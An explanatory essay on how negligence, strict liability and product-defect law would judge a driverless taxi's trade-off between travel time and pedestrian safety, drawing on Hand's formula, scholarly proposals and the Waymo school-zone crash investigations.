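Slowing down on the riskiest streets costs about $73,000 and prevents $2.2 million of harm, so failing to do it is clearly negligent under Hand's formula. Slowing down on all the other streets too would cost another $1.38 million and prevent only $115,000 of harm, so the company has no duty to do that, even though driving 25 mph everywhere is better than driving 30 mph everywhere.

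*Automatorts*, a preliminary working paper by the legal scholar Eric Talley (2019), describes reasonable care as what lawyers and economists call a marginal comparison. Under this test, a driver must take an additional precaution if its expected benefit exceeds its additional cost. The taxi service therefore cannot defend its speed near schools by pointing to its overall benefits.

By the same reasoning, the taxi may have to go even slower. Slowing to 20 mph adds another 36 seconds per mile. On the riskiest twentieth, the extra delay would cost about $109,000, so the company would also have a duty to slow to this speed if doing so prevented more than about 4% of the remaining harm. Each further 5 mph reduction adds more delay than the last, and at some point the safety benefit no longer justifies the delay.

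### Whose time counts

The calculation so far treats a dollar's worth of the passenger's time as equal to a dollar's worth of the child's safety. Governments routinely make this comparison. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* acknowledges that safety rules sometimes slow travel, which is one reason officials need to put a dollar value on delay. But a regulator acts for both the passenger and the child, while the company sells rides only to the passenger.

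The tort scholar Mark Geistfeld has argued that a person's physical security should take priority over other people's economic interests, so weighing the two equally is hard to justify when only one side endangers the other. Economists' measure of the value of safety is also a problem, because they base the value of a statistical life on what people would give up to reduce a risk to themselves. The child's parents might demand much more before agreeing to let someone else add a risk.

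If the court counted the child's safety double, even the narrow calculation, which counts only one avoided collision, would favour 25 mph, because the harm would count as $2.4 million against a delay cost of $1.45 million. Near schools, though, reasonable care requires the slower speed even without that extra weight. Geistfeld's argument matters most on ordinary streets, where the costs and benefits are closer to equal.

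A slow taxi also delays the people behind it. If one car with 1.52 people in it follows each taxi for the whole distance, the cost of the delay rises from $1.45 million to $3.66 million, which is more than the $2.3 million of harm that the taxi's lower speed prevents. The company's lawyers could fairly argue that other people's time counts as much as the passenger's.

But the taxi also slows the car behind it to 25 mph past the parked cars. If that car's driver would have posed as much danger as the taxi, slowing it prevents another $2.3 million of harm, and the lower speed is worthwhile again. A company that counts the benefits of faster traffic also has to count its added danger.

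### Who estimates the danger

A court can't look up the probability (*P*) that a child will step out from behind a van, as it can the monetary value of an hour. The company has the driving records and the simulator, so it will usually know more than anyone else about *P*, but it also has an interest in a low estimate. Negligence law uses the probability that a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand, so a planner's mistaken figure of one in a billion is no defence if ordinary testing would have corrected it. Jurors, however, know that the child did step out, and may overestimate how likely that looked before the crash.

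Slowing down everywhere is worthwhile only if the true danger is at least about 63% of the estimate, while slowing down on just the riskiest streets would still be worthwhile if the estimate were 30 times too high. The child's lawyers therefore have good reason to argue for the narrower precaution, which they could defend with very rough figures.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, doubts that courts could set sensible standards for many of the design decisions behind a self-driving car, such as whether its sensors should be able to detect black ice. He expects courts to demand too much in some cases and too little in others, and to overlook some precautions entirely (*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019).

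Talley argues that a court has to judge the earlier choices of the people who designed the algorithm, because it can't usefully ask whether the algorithm took care in the moment, as it would with a driver. Talley is right about who is responsible, but the planner's log is still useful evidence of how the designers' rule worked in practice.

The company might also argue that driving slowly is dangerous because impatient drivers may overtake, and someone may run into the back of a car that brakes unexpectedly. The formula can include this by subtracting the new harm from the harm prevented. If overtaking drivers caused an extra 0.08 deaths over 10 million miles, the benefit of driving at 25 mph everywhere would fall from $2.3 million to $1.2 million, and reasonable care would no longer require that speed. But the company would need evidence that driving at a steady 25 mph on a 30 mph street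 has this effect, which is very different from stopping suddenly on a highway.

### A proposal to have vehicles compute foreseeability

Kraus and colleagues use that contrast in their proposal for software that would apply Hand's formula to a self-driving car's decisions. Human experts, perhaps helped by a language model, would first build a library of traffic scenarios and agree on how a reasonable automated car would behave in each. The software would then calculate three things:

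- The burden is the difference between the reward or cost that the real car expected and the one it would have expected if it had behaved reasonably.
- The probability comes from predicting how the situation could develop from a chosen starting moment.
- The loss comes from a table of costs for each outcome, based for instance on insurance payments or court awards.

If the burden is less than the probability times the loss, the software classifies the harm as reasonably foreseeable. The ratio between these two values indicates how foreseeable the harm was.

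In one illustration, a ball rolls into a quiet residential street and a child runs after it. The car's chosen driving costs 9,000 and reasonable driving costs 37,000, so the burden of driving reasonably is 28,000. Three seconds before the crash, there is a 60% chance of a death, a 25% chance of a serious injury and a 15% chance of no accident. The expected loss is $1,162,965, which exceeds the burden, so the harm is foreseeable and the car should have slowed down.

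In the other scenario, the same thing happens on a busy highway. Braking hard would make the car behind crash into the automated car and could kill its passengers, which raises the burden of braking to $1,878,000. The expected loss from continuing is lower, at $868,190, so the software classifies the harm as unforeseeable and the car's decision as acceptable.

The proposal mixes up two questions that lawyers usually keep apart. Foreseeability concerns whether a reasonable person would have anticipated a danger, while Hand's formula normally tests whether leaving out a precaution was careless. For example, a driver may foresee that a child could run onto the highway and still be right not to brake hard.

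The result also depends on when the calculation starts. Four seconds before the crash in the residential street, the software predicts no accident, and the expected loss is $7,100, the cost the researchers assign to a crash without injury. With the same burden of 28,000, the child's death would become unforeseeable. Kraus and colleagues recognise that somebody must choose a period in which the car can both predict the danger and respond to it. That choice could decide the taxi's case, because its planner set the speed at 30 mph before any child was visible.

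Another difficulty is that the burden comes partly from the car's reward function, so a company could excuse its own car by giving delay a very large penalty, which would make caution look more burdensome. Kraus and colleagues want to express rewards and losses on the same scale, but someone independent would need to check the conversion. They present the method as a research agenda with many open problems, and the figures are examples, not test results.

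### What speed would the company choose?

Liability also affects the speed the company actually chooses, because damages change the cost of each option. Suppose the company cares only about profit, and slower trips lose it as much in fares as the passengers' lost time is worth. The table uses the earlier figures to show the company's costs over 10 million miles under three rules. Under negligence, the court requires 25 mph on the riskiest streets, and a careless company pays only for the harm its carelessness caused.

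| Company's choice | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph everywhere | $0 | $2.18 million | $4.70 million |
| 25 mph on the riskiest twentieth | $0.07 million | $0.07 million | $2.59 million |
| 25 mph everywhere | $1.45 million | $1.45 million | $3.85 million |

Without liability, the company's cars drive at 30 mph everywhere. Under either negligence or strict liability, they slow down near the schools and nowhere else. Strict liability doesn't slow them any further than negligence does, because paying for the remaining injuries costs the company less than preventing them would.

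Under negligence, the injured children and their families bear the remaining $2.52 million of harm, since the company took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for that harm, at about 25 cents a mile, and will probably pass some of it on in fares. Some passengers would then skip trips that aren't worth the fare to them, which reduces the danger in a way that negligence law can't.

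Strict liability also depends less on what the court understands. If a court wrongly accepted 30 mph near schools because it was within the limit, a company facing only negligence liability could let its cars drive at that speed and pay nothing for injuries. Under strict liability, it would still save money by slowing them down. Shavell's main answer to the problem of black ice is that a company that pays for every injury has a reason to find and use all worthwhile precautions, including those courts don't know about.

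Low awards weaken both rules. If courts valued injuries at the National Safety Council's economic costs, damages would be about a seventh of the loss on USDOT's scale. A precaution that cost $1 million and prevented $2 million of harm would then save a company only about $270,000 in damages, so one that cared only about profit would skip it.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a form of strict responsibility, called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019. Makers of highly automated vehicles would pay for bodily injuries arising from their operation. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the scheme would replace lawsuits against the makers. It would start only once such vehicles made up about a quarter of those registered.

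This scheme would remove the hardest part of the child's case, since nobody would have to find the cost function or argue about the value of 24 seconds. The company would do that calculation, knowing it had to pay for the result. But robotaxis could be common in a few cities long before a quarter of the country's vehicles were automated, and the scheme would not help children in those cities until then.

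### Shavell's payments to the state

Shavell argues that ordinary strict liability fails when two self-driving cars hit each other. Suppose Ann's car and Ben's car collide and each of them loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, which leaves each of them $25,000 worse off, the same as if there were no liability.

Suppose Ann could spend an extra $1,000 on a safer car, which would reduce her expected number of crashes by 0.025. She should buy it, because it would save society 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250, but she doesn't because it would save her only $625. She drives too much for the same reason. If another 1,000 miles adds 0.015 expected crashes, those crashes would cost society $750 but Ann only $375.

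Making the manufacturers liable doesn't help in Shavell's model. Ann's manufacturer pays for Ben's loss and recovers the money by charging Ann for each mile she drives. Ben's manufacturer pays for Ann's loss, so she again bears $25,000 per crash.

Shavell's solution is to have each side pay its damages to the state. Ann would then bear her own $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000 for Ben's, so she would face the full cost of the crash when she chose a car and decided how far to travel. The solution also works if the manufacturers pay the state and charge their customers by the mile. People would insure themselves against their own injuries. Both sides would have a reason to hide a crash, but Shavell expects electronic records to make that difficult.

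The model assumes that buyers know how safe each car is, that manufacturers compete and can measure mileage, and that everyone treats a small chance of a large loss the same as a certain loss equal to its average. The claim that strict liability changes nothing also depends on customers wanting protection from crashes that would hurt them. That motive gives a taxi passenger no reason to pay for the safety of a child on the pavement.

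Shavell recognises that the problem is different when only one side gets hurt. If the taxi company must compensate the child in full, it already bears the whole loss. Making it pay the state instead would add little, and the child would need another source of compensation. His proposal therefore concerns collisions between cars, and is a poor reason to doubt that strict liability would make a taxi company slow down near schools.

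### When other people adjust their behaviour

One weakness of the taxi calculations is the assumption that everyone else behaves the same whatever the company does. In Talley's basic model, an injurer and a victim both choose how much care to take, and the chance of an accident falls as either takes more. An injurer who never has to pay takes no care, and the victim takes none if the injurer always pays. Negligence can give both sides the right incentives, because an injurer who takes proper care avoids liability, so the victim also has a reason to be careful. Strict liability can do the same if careless victims lose their compensation.

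These results depend on courts observing how much care people took and setting the standard at exactly the right level. They also depend on money fully compensating for an injury, which is why fully insured victims stop being careful in the model. Real pedestrians don't want to be run over even if they would be compensated, and small children don't think about damages. The model gives a better reason to be cautious about imposing heavier liability on one technology than another. Talley notes that if automated cars faced strict liability while human drivers faced only negligence, people might avoid automated cars because of the extra cost.

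*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models a lawmaker, the only manufacturer of automated cars, and human drivers. The lawmaker sets a standard of care for each kind of vehicle, the manufacturer decides how much to spend on sensors, and the human drivers respond. When both sides are to blame for a crash, they split the loss according to how far each fell short of its standard.

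In the main simulation, human drivers took less care around automated cars than around each other. As the share of automated cars rose to about 70%, the manufacturer made them safer and human drivers became more careless around them, but crashes still fell overall. When the weight that the manufacturer gave to sensor costs was raised from 0.125 to 0.67, crashes became more frequent as automated cars spread, until those cars made up about 40% of traffic. The researchers said this case might be unrealistic, but thought it showed why a manufacturer driven only by profit needs regulation or subsidy.

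The lawmaker in the model also traded safety for other benefits. It sought to minimise the combined cost of crashes and precautions, and while automated cars were in the minority, the rule that did this best allowed slightly more crashes than a fixed rule that held people and automated cars to the same standard. The size of these effects depends on parameters that Di and colleagues chose for illustration. The model measures care by sensor quality, so it can't show what speed a company would choose, and its only road users are cars.

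## The standard of driving: compared with whom, and may the car break traffic rules

In an ordinary car-crash case, the victim's lawyer shows that the driver was speeding or looking at a phone, and the jury compares this with how a reasonable person drives. Nobody calculates what a few seconds of travel time are worth. A jury judging a driverless taxi also has to compare its driving with that of someone or something else, and the choice of comparison can decide the case.

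| Yardstick | What it means | Speed past the parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or texting | 30 mph, if that is what most people do |
| Attentive driver | A sober person who is watching the danger | Depends on whether the comparison covers the approach or only the braking |
| Careful professional | Someone like a good bus driver, who allows for what might happen | Slower near a school, before any child appears |
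| Best available system | The safest automated car in use | The speed that the safest competitor would choose |

The average driver is the easiest standard for a self-driving car to beat. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that the car starts well ahead of a population that includes drunk and texting drivers. But negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person, who may drive better than most people do, and it makes little allowance for the defendant's weaknesses. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), Minnesota's highest court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing to the ordinary standard after he ran over a seven-year-old boy.

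In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compare the company's software with a simulated attentive driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). NIEON is always alert, and they acknowledge that no real person drives so consistently. They simulated 16 dangerous situations from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software and with NIEON. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10.

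NIEON takes over only once a danger has appeared, at the speed the Waymo car was already driving. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to separate emergency braking and swerving from what they call conflict avoidance, which includes obeying speed limits and allowing for hazards that might be hidden. Choosing between 25 and 30 mph past parked cars is conflict avoidance, so NIEON can't show whether the choice was reasonable.

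Suppose an attentive human takes one second to react, twice as long as the taxi in the parked-cars example. At 30 mph, that person would hit the child at about 28 mph, compared with 18 mph for the taxi. The company could truthfully say its car did better than an attentive human, but the same person would have stopped just short of the child if driving at 20 mph. Koopman similarly pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

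In June 2026, Waymo introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, developed with the Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). It can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the emergency. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying research, and Waymo has released the code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test it. This model is a better standard for judging whether a car may accept more risk for speed or traffic flow, although somebody still has to decide how cautious the simulated driver should be.

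Society already expects more of people who drive for a living. Many American states also require bus and taxi companies to take extra care, mainly of their passengers. Holding a robotaxi to a professional standard toward a child on the street would extend that duty.

### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then sue the manufacturer for negligence whenever its automated system drove in a way that would be negligent in a human. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, explains that the manufacturer would pay because it is the one that needs an incentive to build safe systems. Koopman's standard for comparison is a reasonable driver rather than an average one.

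This proposal would let the child's family argue about the driving instead of the code. They would ask the jury whether a careful person would have passed that row of cars at 30 mph, and would not have to find the collision weight or prove that anyone knowingly accepted the risk. The company could still argue that the victim was partly to blame, as a human driver can. The proposal also keeps the American system in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving.

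One objection is that a human standard can be too lenient. Suppose a self-driving taxi travelling at 20 mph could react in half a second and stop for a child 12 metres ahead, but its designers make it wait another half second to avoid needless braking. It would then hit the child at about 14 mph. An attentive human driver would do the same, so a jury might find no negligence. The family would instead need a product-design claim, which Widen and Koopman would leave available.

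The opposite objection is that the standard is too vague to program. Changing Lanes notes that two good professional drivers may drive quite differently near a school, and that people usually decide only after a crash which risks a driver should have anticipated. A jury could treat every collision as proof that the car should have been going slower. If companies have to justify every such choice, they might keep their taxis away from complicated streets.

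Courts already handle this problem with human drivers, and some signs of danger are obvious in advance. Changing Lanes suggests firm rules for places such as school zones and construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car detected and how it responded, and regulators would commit not to treat a bad outcome as automatic proof of fault. This seems a sensible way to make the standard programmable, though juries would still have to decide how a car should drive on an ordinary street with parked cars.

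### Abbott's reasonable computer

Like Talley, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott worries that imposing strict liability on automated cars but only negligence on human drivers would discourage a switch to automation that could save lives. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes letting a manufacturer escape strict liability by proving that its car is safer on average than a person. The court would then decide whether the car's behaviour was negligent, without examining its design.

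Abbott would restore strict liability if the safety evidence proved wrong, for example if a company had predicted one death per 200 million miles and the victims showed that the real rate was one per 50 million.

Once automated driving became safer and practical to use, Abbott would also judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose someone driving at 40 mph hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have reacted in time. This would not apply if the driver had no affordable automated alternative. Abbott would eventually hold automated cars to the same standard, so a jury considering a crash by a self-driving Audi could hear how quickly self-driving Volvos stop.

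Under the first stage, a child hit by a carefully driven taxi would get no compensation. Abbott expects the public to accept this in return for fewer accidents, but the injured child may not benefit from that reduction.

It is also unclear which computer counts as reasonable. Abbott mentions the industry's customary technology, its average and its safest. If every fleet drives past parked cars at 30 mph, the customary standard excuses them all. A standard based on the safest technology could make a company liable for lacking a rival's slightly better brakes. Abbott's example also has the same gap as NIEON, because it compares how quickly an automated car and a person can stop from 40 mph but doesn't test whether that speed was reasonable.

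### The Santa Monica crash

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign outside the school. According to the NTSB, it then turned left and drove past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. It braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. In Waymo's simulation, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

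Waymo did not name the model it used. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, thinks the company used reasoning similar to NIEON, and the numbers are consistent with that. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the taxi in the parked-cars example, the child would have appeared about 7.4 metres ahead. A person also driving at 17 mph who braked just as hard and took 0.8 seconds to react would have hit her at 14 mph. Waymo's comparison therefore seems to assume that the human drives at the same speed as its car.

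Under the same assumptions, that person would have stopped in time if driving at 13 mph, and the Waymo car would have done so at 16 mph. Koopman argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child was visible, because a child stepping out between cars at drop-off time is an ordinary event. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 for the 40 feet between the end of the slower zone and the crash would have added about a fifth of a second to the trip.

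The car's log could also show whether it broke the 15 mph limit just before the crash. On these figures, the car was about 16 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone when the child appeared. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 mph, or it could already have been doing 17 mph inside the zone.

The investigators have not published a finding of fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the system's intended behaviour in and around school zones, including its adherence to speed limits, among the matters to examine. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the NTSB had cleared the car of reckless behaviour, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not conclude this and describes every aspect as under investigation. Both federal inquiries were still open in June 2026, according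 to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Federal law bars the NTSB's final reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a jury would have to reach its own view.

Waymo clearly passes the average-driver test and probably the attentive-driver test if the comparison covers only braking. Under Widen and Koopman's standard, the family would have a good argument that a careful person would have driven more slowly past that queue. Waymo could reply that 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit, but California also requires drivers to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. Under Abbott's proposal, Waymo's safety record would probably qualify it for a negligence standard, and the family might then need evidence of how other automated cars approach a school.

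### "Everyone speeds"

A company whose taxi was speeding might argue that the car was only doing what other drivers do. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care because it can show what is practical and what other people expect, but it isn't an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with weather reports by radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

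The fact that people speed is weak evidence that speeding is reasonable, since they may do it because they are late or unlikely to be caught. According to the NTSB, which is investigating Waymo's part in such incidents, six vehicles passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 while it was stopped to let children on or off. The number of vehicles that pass a stopped bus doesn't make passing it any safer for a child crossing in front.

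Common practice can also count against the company. If most robotaxi fleets slow down beside parked cars, a jury may ask why this one did not. A fleet operator also has less reason than a human driver to blame habit, because its engineers can change the speed of every taxi with one update.

### "Keeping up with traffic is safer"

In many American states, breaking a safety law can itself prove negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. Under the Third Restatement, an unexcused violation is negligent if the law was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. The jury doesn't then ask whether a reasonable person might have done the same. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave a classic statement of the rule in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a case about a buggy driven at night without lights.

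Speed limits protect pedestrians from being hit, so a taxi that hit the child while doing 35 mph on the 30 mph street would clearly fall within the rule. The victim must still show that the violation caused the injury. The company could argue that a taxi obeying the limit would also have hit the child, at 18 mph instead of about 27. It might then avoid paying for injuries that the slower impact would also have caused.

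Other courts give violations less weight. California law presumes negligence but lets the defendant show that they did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Some states treat a violation only as evidence for the jury to consider. In Britain, a breach of the Highway Code, the official guide to road rules, can help prove liability but does not settle it.

The Restatement excuses a violation in five situations:

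- The person's childhood, disability or physical incapacity made it reasonable.
- The person took reasonable care in trying to obey the law.
- The person neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the law apply.
- The authorities presented the requirement to the public in a confusing way.
- Obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying.

None of the five excuses covers saving time or relieving congestion. A company that deliberately programs its cars to speed can realistically use only the last one, that obeying the law would have been more dangerous than breaking it. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two people walked on the side of a highway that New York law required pedestrians to avoid. They did so because traffic was much heavier on the other side. New York's highest court refused to treat this as negligence in itself, since obeying the rule would have put them in greater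 danger.

To use it, the company would need evidence that driving at the limit is more dangerous on the road in question. A much-cited 1964 study by David Solomon found that cars travelling far below or far above the average speed on rural highways had more crashes. But some of the slow cars were slowing to turn, which made low speed look more dangerous than it was. The argument is plausible for a car joining a fast highway, but on a city street with parked cars, a taxi can usually obey the limit and let impatient drivers wait or pass.

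The same reasoning applies when a Waymo car crosses a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck. If the car hits an oncoming vehicle, the company can't excuse the crossing by showing that most people would have done the same. It would have to show that waiting was more dangerous, perhaps because the stopped car was likely to be hit from behind, or that another legal exception applied.

Traffic laws usually address a human driver, so it may be unclear who broke the law when there isn't one. Widen and Koopman's proposal would remove that doubt in negligence claims. California passed a law in 2024 under which, from July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

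### The British consultation on breaking the rules

In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise governments on law reform, published a preliminary consultation paper on automated vehicles. They asked whether automated cars should ever break traffic rules on purpose, and raised three possibilities.

One was to let the cars exceed speed limits within the tolerance police already allow. Police guidance suggests prosecuting drivers from 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. At 35 mph, the taxi would save another 17 seconds a mile but hit the child about 9 mph faster. The tolerance allows for imprecision in speedometers and human control, so software that can hold a steady speed needs it less.

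The Commissions also asked whether a car may mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving. The first two reasons could justify driving carefully onto an empty pavement because someone else's safety is at stake. Keeping traffic moving is a much weaker reason to drive where pedestrians expect to be safe from cars.

The third possibility was to let a car edge through a crowd, at some risk of injuring a pedestrian who didn't move. A car that always waits could be stuck outside a stadium for an hour, and people might block it for fun. But edging forward works by making people fear that the car will hit them. Someone who is blind or has trouble walking may not move in time, so a company would need to show that the car could stop before touching anyone.

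The consultation did not lead to a general permission for any of these. In their final report in 2022, the Commissions favoured a forum in which government, developers and others could work out how road rules should apply to automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required a self-driving car to be capable of travelling safely and legally. The safety standard is tied to careful and competent human drivers, and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This allows for occasional mistakes, but a car programmed to do 35 mph in a 30 mph zone would break the law every time it used that setting.

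Legislators can also write sensible exceptions into the rules. British drivers may cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear enough to do so safely. German law has a procedure for when an automated car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must put itself in a low-risk state, such as a stop, and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. This takes longer than letting the software decide, but it means that an identifiable person judged that particular manoeuvre.

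### "The fleet is safer than people overall"

Waymo's overall record is very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58.

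*Rise of the machines* (2026), an independent study released as a preprint by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered several companies' automated cars, and judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

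These comparisons have limits. Teoh and colleagues couldn't match the human figures by time of day or type of vehicle, and deciding which crashes people would report is partly subjective. Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that Waymo uses pre-mapped urban roads. None of this makes it likely that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers overall.

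Negligence law judges the act that caused the injury. A surgeon with the best record in the hospital is still liable for carelessly leaving a swab inside a patient. Much of a robotaxi's safety advantage over human drivers comes from never being drunk, tired or distracted, and it would keep that advantage if it slowed down beside parked cars.

A bad setting may also cause harm too rarely to affect the average. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. If a faster setting had injured two more children over the same period, the reduction would still round to 82%.

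The school-bus investigations are a real example. In 2025, a Waymo car prompted the first of them by driving around a stopped bus while students were getting off, according to NHTSA. Waymo deployed a software fix that November, but most of the incidents behind the November 2026 recall query happened afterwards, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo has said its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman disputes this and thinks the available data suggest they may be ten times worse.

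Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo distinguish between comparing a system's total risk with that of human drivers and looking for unreasonable risk in particular events. They say the relationship between the two assessments is unclear. Abbott gives the overall comparison more legal weight than Widen and Koopman do, but uses it only to decide whether negligence should replace strict liability. If a self-driving car were safer than people overall but worse at avoiding white cars, Abbott would still let the owner of a white car it hit argue that the collision was negligent.

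The best case for the fleet-average defence is that extra caution could cause more injuries than it prevents, by putting passengers off safer cars. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose slowing to 25 mph past parked cars would prevent one injury every 10 million miles, but some passengers would find the taxis too slow and drive themselves. If they drove more than about 320,000 of those 10 million miles, or 3.2%, the added crashes would outnumber the injuries prevented. A jury considering the case of a child hit by a taxi would not see the people who would have been hurt in those added crashes.

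This is a serious argument against demanding very slow driving everywhere, though a crash count gives the same weight to a minor injury in a car as to a child's broken skull. The argument is much weaker against slow driving near schools, because slowing down only there would add an average of 1.2 seconds per mile, and it is hard to believe that 3% of passengers would give up robotaxis over that.

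## When the trade makes the car a defective product

The child's family could also claim that the taxi was a defective product. The court would then ask whether the design was safe enough, and the family wouldn't have to show who at the company chose 30 mph or what that person knew.

Product liability claims are rare after ordinary crashes. Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* reports that between 5,000 and 12,000 American claims over drivers' negligence have ended each year since 2000, while product claims against vehicle manufacturers have fallen below 50 a year. Driverless cars should change this, because the manufacturer's software makes the decisions a driver used to make. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, Smith (2017) expected the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs.

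### A reasonable alternative design

In most American states, liability would depend mainly on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident. Under the products liability part of the Third Restatement, a design is defective if such an alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. This test grew out of the older risk-utility test, which weighs the added danger of the chosen design against its added benefits. Some states still use the older test.

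The taxi's design saves 24 seconds a mile but puts children who step into the street in more danger. The calculation is the same as under Hand's formula for negligence, so a design that doesn't slow the taxi on the riskiest streets fails the test.

The claim is easier to prove in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an injured person there has had to show only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The taxi company, which has the driving records, would have to justify the choice of 30 mph.

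In a fuel tank case, the family's expert might have to design a stronger tank and show that it would fit the car at a reasonable cost, but with software, the safer design may already exist.

| Alternative design | How it helps the family | What the company could answer |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier release that drove at 25 mph | It has already run on the same cars | The newer release also fixed other faults |
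| The same software with a higher collision weight | It costs almost nothing to make | The weight affects every manoeuvre |
| A 25 mph cap near schools | It affects few miles and is easy to explain | Cars behind may run into the taxi |
| A competitor's software | It shows that the industry can do better | It may need different sensors or maps |

In the earlier example, the taxis began driving at 30 mph after an engineer doubled the delay penalty in March. If a replay of the crash shows that the February release would have stopped in time, that is evidence that a safer design was practical and would have prevented the injury. The company might reply that the March release also made the cars better at detecting cyclists, but engineers can usually keep that improvement and restore the old delay penalty. Separating changes this way is much harder with two versions of a fuel tank.

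The earlier release is also easier for the family to use as evidence. In federal court, they generally can't prove a defect by pointing to a repair made after the accident, although they can use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. February's release came before the accident, so this restriction doesn't apply to it.

If the child had stepped out only 10 metres ahead, the taxi would have hit the child at about 26 mph with March's release and 18 mph with February's. The family could then claim for the additional injuries caused by the higher speed. If nobody can separate those from the injuries that the slower impact would have caused, the manufacturer is liable for all of them under the Third Restatement.

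### Why changing one number may not be simple

According to the Restatement's official comments, an alternative design isn't good enough if it would have saved this victim but introduced other dangers at least as great. The company would therefore look for evidence that driving more slowly causes more rear-end collisions. On the earlier figures, driving at 25 mph everywhere has a net benefit of $0.85 million per 10 million miles. At $310,000 per minor injury, three extra minor injuries in rear-end collisions over that distance would cancel the benefit.

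The narrower change, which slows the taxis to 25 mph on the riskiest twentieth of their miles, has a net benefit of about $2.1 million. Seven extra minor injuries on those 500,000 miles would cancel that benefit. That rate, about one injury every 70,000 miles, is implausibly high for a car travelling steadily at 25 mph near a school.

Raising the collision weight to fix one situation could make the car too cautious in others. To make the planner slow down past the parked cars, the weight had to rise from 1 million to more than 240 million. At that weight, the largest increase in collision probability the planner would accept to save 10 seconds at a junction falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 24 million, and the taxi might never turn across traffic. An expert who proposed this change without testing it in other situations would be easy to discredit.

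A learned system may be harder still to correct. If engineers retrain it with a higher penalty for hitting pedestrians, it may also merge or turn differently, so the company would have to test everything again. Sisask and colleagues' policy was easier to adjust because a single input controlled how carefully it drove. For other learned systems, engineers can add a separate speed cap that overrides the neural network on certain streets. If a company's system allows no such correction, the family could argue that putting it on the road was itself a poor design choice.

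A company could also object that after almost any crash, someone can find a setting that would have prevented it. Marchant and Bazzi worry that because automated cars can sense and react better than people, lawyers will be able to argue that the car should have avoided almost any collision, including one that someone else caused. They fear the resulting liability could discourage a technology that saves lives.

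A court can guard against this by asking whether the alternative would have looked better before the crash, across all the distances at which children step out. Slowing down near schools passes that test, but a setting that made the taxi wait longer at an earlier junction does not, because it would have prevented the crash only by chance, by delaying the taxi until the child had crossed.

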